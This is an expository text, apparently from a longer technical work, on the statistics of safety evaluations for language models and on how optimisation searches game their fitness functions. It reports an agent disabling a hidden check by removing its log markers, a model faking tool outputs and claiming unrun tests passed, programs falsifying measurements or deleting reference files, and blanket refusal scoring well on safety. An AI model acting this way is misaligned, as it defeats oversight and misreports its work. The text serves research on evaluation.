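The simple search at the start of this subject cut a chatbot's violations from 12 in 100 conversations to 5 in 100. The standard errors of those rates are 3.2 and 2.2 percentage points, so the standard error of their difference is 3.9 points (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 7-point drop is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that a test at the 5% level requires, so it could be due to chance.

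When violations are rare, estimating their rate $p$ from $n$ cases gives a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of violations. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 violations, or 100,000 cases at a rate of 0.1%.

### Where the noise comes from

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a different set of prompts would have given a different rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources. With $N$ prompts and $K$ replies to each, the variance of the measured rate is

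$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{K}\right).$$

Suppose the overall violation rate is 1%. If every prompt has a 1% chance of causing a violation, ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts are as informative as one reply to each of 10,000 prompts. If 1% of prompts always cause a violation and the rest never do, the extra nine replies to each prompt add no information.

Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions, which favours averaging several replies to each question. But harmful requests seem to differ from one another far more than the coding and mathematics questions in Wang's examples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to safety-tuned models. With greedy decoding,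 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Greedy decoding, which Qiu and colleagues use to make candidates comparable, therefore misses many such failures.

Small changes of wording matter too. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million. Under the worst of 25 innocent rewordings it was 19%. (Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the shift somewhat.)

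Rewordings of the same request are not independent cases. If a test set contains 40 requests in 25 wordings each, and results for the same request correlate at 0.2, its 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 170 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation.

The scorer also adds noise, even if it is never updated. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring the choice of language model judge and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53 to 70% too small in applications to safety and ideology. Scoring more replies with the same judge and instructions does not reduce the error from these choices.

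### What a clean test proves

When a test finds no violations, the standard error formula gives zero, which is clearly wrong, so the rule of three replaces it. A candidate with violation rate $p$ gets through $n$ cases without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. This probability falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate is $3/n$. A test of 300 cases with no violations therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a rate of 0% published without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that the count was zero.

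Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test that finds no violations should change someone's beliefs about the violation rate. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, such a result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result is strong evidence for the lower one. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

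About 4,600 prompts without a violation would shift the odds tenfold in favour of a true violation rate of 0.05% over 0.1%. However, a candidate whose true rate is 0.05% has only a 10% chance of completing that many prompts without a violation, so in practice a tester has to count violations and compare the counts.

### Comparing two rare rates

The usual formula for the number of cases per candidate is

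$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the bracket is 0.0015 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so $n$ is about 47,000. The two candidates would then have about 47 and 24 violations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the same approximation.

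| Rates to tell apart | Cases per candidate |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 470,000 |

Giving 47,000 cases to each of 30 candidates would take 1.41 million replies per round. At a tenth of a cent per score, 500 rounds would cost about $705,000. Evolution strategies do not need such precise scores, because they average many noisy ones and a single wrong ranking does little harm. The full test makes sense once, at the end, to check whether the final candidate is safer than the original.

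### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search tests 30 candidates in one round, each on 200 cases, and every candidate has a true violation rate of 1%. Each candidate has a 13% chance of showing no violations ($0.99^{200}$). The chance that at least one of the 30 does so is $1 - 0.866^{30}$, or about 99%, and on average four will. The search would report a candidate as violation-free even though its true rate is 1%, the same as every other candidate's.

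Selection also makes the rule of three unreliable. A clean run of 200 cases gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation rate. If all 30 candidates had a true rate of 2%, there would be a 41% chance that at least one had a clean run, and its bound would be too low. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 30 candidates corrects for this but raises the bound to 3.2%. Testing the winner on fresh cases is usually better, because those cases weren't used to choose it.

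Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the illusion. If $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores and $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, the best of $K$ candidates looks better than it is by about

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 2.04 for 30. If 30 candidates all have a true violation rate of 10% and each is tested on 200 cases, $\sigma$ is 2.1 percentage points and the winner's measured rate would be about 5.7%.

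They also measured the effect in GEPA, using validation sets of 16 items and 600 new items.

| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting banking requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA did not find better prompts with the larger set, because the smaller set needed fewer evaluations per revision and so let it try about ten times as many revisions. A small validation set can therefore be good enough for searching even if it is useless for reporting the result.

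In Hu and Tang's search loops with 16 items, testing the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. They also tried a stricter loop that kept a winner only if it beat the current prompt on a second half of the items. This did not improve the search, which ended 1.6 points below the simple loop, a difference within chance.

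### Spending evaluations better

Testing every candidate on the same prompts with the same random seeds requires no extra evaluations and cancels much of the noise, since a difficult prompt counts against all of them. Suppose two candidates have violation rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, and the better one fails only on cases where the worse one also fails. The number of cases needed to tell them apart then falls from 47,000 to about 16,000.

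Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, go further and use the same random numbers to sample each token from every model. Two models with the same token probabilities then produce the same token. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. They expect it to help most when the models are similar, such as variants of one original, as the candidates are in most searches over weights. Wang considers fixed seeds brittle and prefers averaging. Long replies support that view, because shared random numbers probably do little to keep two replies comparable once they diverge.

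**Racing.** A race tests all the candidates on a few cases, drops those that are clearly behind, and uses the evaluations this saves to test the rest further. *CAPO: Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) adds racing to a prompt search (it shares only its name with Dong and colleagues' method). The search runs every prompt on the same block of cases and drops a prompt once enough others beat it in a paired t-test. Racing made the search faster, saving 44% of evaluations on average, but with the full budget it did not improve the final prompts.

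Racing works poorly for rare violations because early blocks contain so few of them. At a rate of 1%, a block of 30 cases has no violations 74% of the time. Suppose one candidate has a rate of 0.5%, 31 others have 1%, and the race drops half of the 32 after 100 cases, breaking ties at random. It would drop the best candidate about 28% of the time. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum number of cases before its statistical race can eliminate anything. For a violation count, that minimum should be high enough to expect several violations per candidate. *AdaEva* also stores every result so that candidates that survive into later rounds need not repeat old cases.

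**Retesting the best candidates.** Testing 30 candidates on 200 cases each takes 6,000 evaluations. Another 6,000 would be enough to test the best three on 2,000 new cases each, which would reduce the standard error for a 1% violation rate from 0.7 percentage points to 0.2. *HERO* (2026) uses a similar method for prompts that write programs. It compares candidates on 50 shared examples, archives the promising ones, and runs a second race among them at the end.

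**Oversampling risky prompts.** Suppose 1% of users' prompts are risky and lead to violations 9% of the time, while the other 99% do so only 0.01% of the time. The overall violation rate is then about 0.1%. A test with 5,000 prompts of each kind would greatly overstate this rate, so each result is weighted by the prompt type's share in real use divided by its share in the test. A violation on a risky prompt counts as 0.02 and one on any other prompt as 1.98. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, and these 10,000 prompts measure it as precisely as about 47,000 prompts sampled at random from real use.

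The drawback is that anything unrelated to risk becomes harder to measure. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only 5,100 here, so the same test would measure usefulness less precisely than 10,000 ordinary prompts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It samples posts in proportion to their views and a model's risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that even posts that look harmless can be selected. Without that constant, the estimate could never include violations that the risk model misses completely.

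As with limits, the search can use classifier scores to rank candidates that have the same violation count, without running more evaluations. The final test should still use the count.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A million replies would contain only about ten instances of an event with a probability of one in 100,000, so an estimate of that probability would have a relative error of about 30%. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often. They alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which weakens its tendency to refuse. To keep the sampling close to the original model, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or return to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, the same kind of search that Wen and Topcu used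 for robots.

Each harmful reply $y$ then gets a weight equal to its probability $p(y)$ under the original model divided by its probability $q(y)$ under the altered one. With $h(y) = 1$ for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Importance sampling estimates how often a model commits rare violations by sampling replies from an altered version of the model and correcting for the change in probability. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a violation. This technique matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

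The check is weak for the rarest failures. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with true rates from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000. The method also needs access to the weights and relies on a judge model to recognise harm.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events, down to one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. They trained the altered model with gradients, using a graded signal to make the event more likely, then used the yes-or-no definition of the event to compute the estimate. A penalty kept the altered model from concentrating on a few easy examples, which would have made the weights unstable. For one family of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times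 as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to detect a halved rate. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the events in this family were defined by whether particular tokens appeared, not by whether the model gave harmful advice.

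Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without needing a second one. They periodically shift more of the sampling to unfinished replies whose internal activations suggest that the rare event is coming. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address variation between prompts by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small test set to predict how often worse ones will appear in use. All these methods could reduce the sampling needed for a final safety test. Using them in every round of a search would be harder, because each candidate is a different model and may need its own altered version.

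### False positives when violations are rare

A larger sample does not correct a classifier's mistakes. If $\theta$ is the true violation rate, $r$ the share of violations that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags, the measured rate is

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

When $\theta$ is small, nearly all replies are harmless, so even a tiny $f$ produces many false alarms. Dobi and colleagues note that with a true rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are harmless. The table extends this example to two candidates, with true rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, using a classifier that catches 90% of violations.

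| False positive rate | Measured rates | False alarms among the worse candidate's flags | Cases needed per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.090% and 0.045% | 0% | 52,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.190% and 0.145% | 53% | 130,000 |
| 1% | 1.089% and 1.045% | 92% | 840,000 |

With a false positive rate of 1%, halving the true violation rate lowers the measured rate by only 4%. A candidate could achieve the same drop by producing slightly fewer harmless replies that the classifier wrongly flags.

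The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation for the true rate, $\theta = (m-f)/(r-f)$. In the last row, this turns 1.089% back into 0.1%, but only if $f$ is exactly 1%. If the tester estimated $f$ at 1.1%, the corrected rate would be negative. Estimating $f$ with a standard error of 0.02 points would take about 250,000 human-labelled harmless replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge barely separates good replies from bad.

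A classifier that flags nothing may still have missed violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models for agents that handle transactions, argues that a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If such labels show that the judge catches a share $r$ of violations, the rule of three's upper bound for $n$ cases with no flags rises from $3/n$ to $3/(rn)$. For a judge that catches one in five, 3,000 cases with no flags support an upper bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

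When violations are rare, having people check every flagged reply often takes less work than correcting the rate afterwards. In the last row of the table, checking would remove the false positives and bring the test back to 52,000 cases per candidate. People would have to read about 1,100 flagged replies out of the 104,000 from both candidates. The comparison would then be fair as long as the classifier misses the same share of each candidate's violations.

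## How searches have gamed their fitness functions

Retesting a winner on fresh cases removes the part of its score that came from luck. It does not help when the scorer mistakenly rewards something the candidate does, because the mistake repeats on every new case. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the fitness function. The score rises in a way that does not serve the safety aim, or that harms it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the search keeps whatever scores well.

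A search can exploit what the scorer does not detect, the formula that combines several scores, the test cases, or the system that records the results. Few published cases come from searches for safer behaviour, and the best documented of those involves the recording system.

### Blind spots in the scorer

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt search in commercial use. A language-model judge assessed the reasons a system gave for the defects it reported. One revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision, the share of its reported defects that were real, did not change.

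Some prompts happened to use words that the judge scored well, and the search kept those prompts without needing any model of how the judge worked. A toxicity classifier that reacts to identity words can be gamed in the same way.

### The formula that combines the scores

When a fitness function adds several scores together, a search can settle on candidates that earn the easy scores and fail the hard one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models with GRPO on correctness plus a second reward, such as a bonus for replies under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a small Qwen model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The same model trained on the sum of the two rewards incorrectly answered 1 in eight tokens. Other models wrote programs that exited at once to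 earn a bonus for speed, or reversed the sign of their final answer to pass a check on the sign.

Neither reward was flawed on its own. Suppose a quick guess always earns the brevity point and is correct 10% of the time, while careful work produces a short, correct reply 10% of the time and a long reply otherwise. Of those long replies, 90% are correct.

| Strategy | Average correctness | Average brevity | Sum |
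|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Careful work | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

Guessing scores higher, although careful work is right nine times as often. If $\eta$ is the chance that one reply earns both points and $\rho$ is the success rate of the long replies, guessing leads by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is positive unless either rate is exactly 1. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO ends up guessing wherever it starts. Their proof covers only GRPO, but the table applies to any search that maximises the sum, because the formula itself favours guessing.

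Halving the brevity bonus would fix this example, since careful work would then score higher, 0.96 to 0.60. In the experiments, though, lower weights only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Awarding the bonus only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, a four-billion-parameter model solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22% under the plain sum.

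Blanket refusal can be a low-effort way to score well on a safety objective. If a reply earns one point for being harmless and another for being useful, a refusal always earns the first point. On borderline requests, where a careful answer sometimes earns neither, refusing may score higher overall.

### The test cases

A search also adapts to errors in its test cases. Wahi reports a separate incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt, because the score depended on those labels.

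Selection can produce candidates that behave differently under test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, includes an older case. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to block any mutation that made them copy faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

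Copying speeds in the main population kept rising anyway. The surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received the particular inputs that the test environment supplied. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones. In response, the organisms evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and then spread quickly.

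These programs were far too simple to know that someone was testing them. Deleting the ones that failed was enough to favour programs that passed the test without having the property it was meant to measure. The random strategy is especially worrying for rare violations, which a short test usually misses anyway.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an evolutionary search over the code of a coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. In each iteration it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, and the parent writes a change to its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the search mainly to improve programming ability, raising the share of tasks solved on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. They also used it on a problem closer to safety.

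The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes falsely claimed to have used tools. When its input was very long, it wrote out a command and the command's output as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

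Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to reduce these false claims. Each agent attempted three programming tasks, which the researchers considered enough because an agent that invents tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use. An agent with a clean log could earn a second point if the model used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

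The agent's code wrote a special marker into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for markers, because one appearing there meant the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two agents of interest, which the paper calls nodes 96 and 114.

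Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors first improved how the code recorded tool use. Later changes included several attempted fixes, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when the code had no record of it. This was a real but partial improvement.

Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. The change that produced this score removed the log markers that the check looked for, so the check reported no false claims even though the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

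A reviewer could easily have approved that change. It replaces the markers with a neater record of each tool call, and a comment in the code describes this as a switch to a structured format. The edit does not mention the check. It broke an explicit instruction, but the code does not show whether the model was trying to defeat the check or just tidying up. In either case, the search would have ranked node 114 first and favoured it as a parent, and any descendant that inherited the new logging code would also have escaped the check.

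Hiding the checking functions from the agent seems to have reduced gaming, because Zhang and colleagues saw it more often when the agent could read them. They give no counts for either condition, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The functions that checked for markers were hidden, but the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, so the search could still change it.

The researchers found the problem because the archive preserves every modification, so they could trace how node 114 arose. A team that looked only at final scores would have deployed node 114, whose check was disabled, instead of node 96, which had improved.

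Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a cruder version of the same failure. An evolutionary search for repairs to faulty programs compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The comparison then gave perfect scores to that candidate and others in the population, although all were still broken.

### Reports from AlphaEvolve users

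Searches can game an evaluator even when they cannot modify it. AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's evolutionary search over Python programs, in which language models write the changes and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking was a frequent cause of failure for 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments.

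One mathematician described a program that created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, which Python allows. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the list's code returns, so a candidate program can falsify a measurement without modifying the evaluator. Other programs returned an unexpected type of data that the evaluation function scored too highly.

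DeepMind had added a critique agent, a language model that looks for known loopholes in the set-up before a search begins. It caught many common loopholes, but new ones still emerged during searches. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users learned to run a short experiment, inspect the best programs, close the loophole and start again.

The study relies on interviews and usage logs and does not report what share of experiments went wrong. Its users were also working on mathematics, where they could often recognise a fake result by looking at it. A false improvement in safety may be harder to spot. Gaming probably also depends on the language models that write the changes. Biddulph and Carroll found that the models revising prompts in GEPA seemed to avoid suggesting gaming strategies unless asked.

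### Do evolution strategies game less than reinforcement learning?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on length:

$$R = -\,\lvert \text{length of reply} - \text{length of shortest correct answer} \rvert,$$

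measured in characters. They rescaled it so that 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant a difference of 2,000 characters. If the shortest correct answer is "Red", any reply of three characters gets full marks.

Training used only two prompts, a simple sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. The test used eight other prompts, with 20 replies to each. Every setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations. GRPO sampled 30 replies per prompt in each iteration, and ES tested 30 candidates, so both methods used the same number of replies. Some GRPO runs had a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the original.

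GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had no penalty or a penalty weight of 0.01. Larger penalties prevented this. ES produced no nonsense in any run, even without a penalty. The table covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85.

| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation between runs | Nonsense replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.054 | In some runs, excluded from the average |
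| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 0.060 | In some runs, excluded from the average |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 0.038 | None |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 | 0.062 | None |
| ES, $\sigma$ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.004 | None |
| ES, $\sigma$ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.008 | None |

Qiu and colleagues do not state how many runs they excluded. They must have excluded at least one of the four runs in each of the first two rows, and they presumably kept at least two in each, since both rows include a standard deviation. That would mean two to four of these eight GRPO runs gamed the reward, compared with none of the 12 ES runs (three noise scales with four runs each). If gaming were unrelated to the method, the probability that every case would fall in the GRPO group would be 15% with two cases and 1% with four. Zero cases in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 22% for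 ES.

Because of the exclusion, the averages compare ES only with GRPO runs that did not produce nonsense. They do not show how much reward the nonsense received, which may have been high, since two meaningless symbols in place of "Paris" would score 0.9985. The ES averages of 0.889 and 0.919 correspond to replies that missed the target length by 222 and 162 characters, so gaming the reward would have raised the ES score considerably. ES may have avoided this because it is less prone to such exploits, or just because it searched less thoroughly.

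The experiment also uses a narrow definition of gaming. Qiu and colleagues assessed the models by reward and KL divergence, using the divergence as a rough guide to whether the answers were still good. A fluent wrong answer of the right length would get full reward without looking like nonsense. GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.0167 scored 0.911 without producing any nonsense, so a small penalty was enough to prevent it, although the researchers had to try 11 weights to learn this.

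There seems to be no independent replication, and no comparison of ES and reinforcement learning on a reward for safety. The closest evidence comes from a population search over text rather than weights. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods given the same budget for finding high-scoring strategies in 32 simulated systems of regulation, based on real rules with known loopholes. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, and the population search still found 53%.

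### The argument about narrow exploits

One of the two explanations Qiu and colleagues offer for their result is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many more chances than ES to find by chance a symbol that games the reward.

The other explanation is smoothing. ES improves the average score of noisy copies of a model, so an exploit that stops working in most of the copies will score badly.

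Suppose an honest model scores 0.90, an exploit scores 1.00, and a model that does neither scores 0.50. All the noisy copies of the honest model stay honest, so its neighbourhood averages 0.90. If a share $p$ of the exploiting model's copies keep the exploit, its neighbourhood averages

$$1.00\,p + 0.50\,(1-p) = 0.50 + 0.50\,p.$$

Under these assumptions, the argument is correct. ES favours the honest model unless $p$ is above 0.8, whereas a method that compared only the two models themselves would always favour the exploit.

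However, averaging protects against an exploit only if the exploit is narrower than the honest solution, and many ways of gaming a safety score are not narrow. Blanket refusal is probably very broad, because a model that refuses everything is likely to keep refusing after a small change to its weights. In that case $p$ is close to 1 and averaging offers no protection. Even copies damaged by the noise may keep a good score, because garbled text rarely contains usable instructions for making a poison. In *Aligned but Fragile*, the model still did not comply with most harmful requests under the strongest noise.

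Disabling a check lets an even broader range of candidates score well. After the candidate in Lehman and colleagues' example had deleted the files, even its broken neighbours got perfect scores. The same reasoning applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it changes code instead of adding noise to weights. Once the markers are gone, almost any further change to the agent leaves the score unchanged.

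Averaging can also favour the exploit over the honest solution. Telling a dangerous question about cleaning products from a sensible one requires finer judgement than refusing both, and noise may disrupt that judgement more easily than it disrupts blanket refusal. If only 70% of the honest model's copies stay honest in the example above, its neighbourhood averages 0.78. The exploit then scores higher if more than 56% of its own copies keep it. A fitness function that gives enough credit for useful answers would lower the score of blanket refusal, but that protection would come from the fitness function, not from ES.

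In the Sudoku runs of Dailey and colleagues, the model came to outscore all its noisy copies, so a model trained with ES need not sit on a broad plateau of equally good models. This is a further reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the argument, which compares the averages of two neighbourhoods.

The two explanations could be tested separately. Adding noise to the weights of a GRPO model that produces nonsense would show whether its exploit is narrow. Training ES with a much smaller $\sigma$ would weaken the effect of averaging while keeping greedy decoding. If the resulting ES models still avoided nonsense, the neighbourhood argument would lose much of its support. The conciseness experiment is modest evidence that ES avoids one kind of exploit, but no evidence that it avoids blanket refusal or tampering with a check.

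### Why pushing harder on a proxy can make things worse

Gaming can also appear gradually, after a fitness function has worked well at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small models and tracked its scores from both the small and large models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's rose at first and then fell.

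For best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score, they fitted the true score with the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Wahi cites a bound showing that best-of-$n$ moves the model by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Taking the bound as the actual distance, with made-up constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, gives these true scores:

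| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |

Choosing from 10,000 replies takes a thousand times as much computation as choosing from ten and gives a slightly worse result. The proxy's score would improve steadily throughout, so it could not be used to decide where to stop.

This shape is common but not universal. Wahi notes that a proxy which overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting harder on it does no harm. In other work that Wahi reviews, the true score rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on the proxy. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the replies that the search is moving towards.

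For the same reason, Wahi argues that distance from the original model cannot by itself rank methods by how vulnerable they are, because a small move may reach a nearby exploit while a large one may be harmless. For instance, a model that refuses half of all requests needs a KL divergence of only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to refuse them all. Choosing the best of ten replies moves a model twice as far, as the table above shows. The low KL divergence of Qiu and colleagues' ES models is therefore weak evidence that they would not game a safety score.

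### When the evaluation leaves something out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some distortion is unavoidable whenever an evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about. They adapt a result from economics about employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer cannot measure. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. If $w_i$ is the true importance of quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, the system acts as if the importance were

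$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures it,} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Unmeasured qualities lose the largest share of their weight. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than they should and that overall quality falls below the best achievable level.

Suppose politeness and sound judgement about dangerous requests matter equally, but the classifier measures only politeness, with a weight equal to its true importance. Suppose also that quality grows with the square root of effort. An ideal system would split its effort evenly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 80% of the effort goes to politeness, and total quality is 5% below the ideal. With $\lambda = 0.9$, 99% goes to politeness, and total quality is 23% below the ideal.

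If its assumptions hold, the result applies to ES and prompt search as much as to GRPO, because it does not depend on how the system is optimised. But it compares the outcome with an ideal use of the same resources, so it does not prove that optimisation makes unmeasured behaviour worse than it was before. The result also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve the others. If training a model to be polite also improved its judgement, the shortfall from the ideal could be smaller or disappear.

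Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as AI systems gain tools, because each tool can interact with the others. Suppose each tool adds one quality to check, and one in five pairs of tools adds another. Five tools then create seven qualities, and 50 tools create 295. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover 71% of the qualities with five tools and 17% with 50. Coverage tends towards zero unless the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. This assumes that each check covers a single quality, but a test of whether the whole task ended safely might cover many at once.

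They also conjecture that agents above some capability threshold would move from gaming an evaluation to actively degrading it, but they support this with only a partial analysis. The deleted files and missing markers show that a search can disable a check long before its candidates are that capable, if the check depends on something the candidates can change.

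## Testing whether a better score means safer behaviour

The fitness score shows the same kind of improvement whether a search has made a system safer or gamed the fitness function. A team can distinguish the two only with measurements that had no influence on the search. It should therefore freeze the final candidate and run it alongside the original system on prompts that the search never used. A second evaluator should score the replies first, to help decide which ones people should read.

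### A held-out evaluator

The second evaluator should be trained on different data labelled by different annotators, and should preferably use a different definition of harm. If most of the improvement disappears on the second evaluator, the search was probably exploiting quirks of the classifier it optimised against. Saglam and Kalogerias ran this kind of check on TIDE with Detoxify, which is only partly independent of Perspective.

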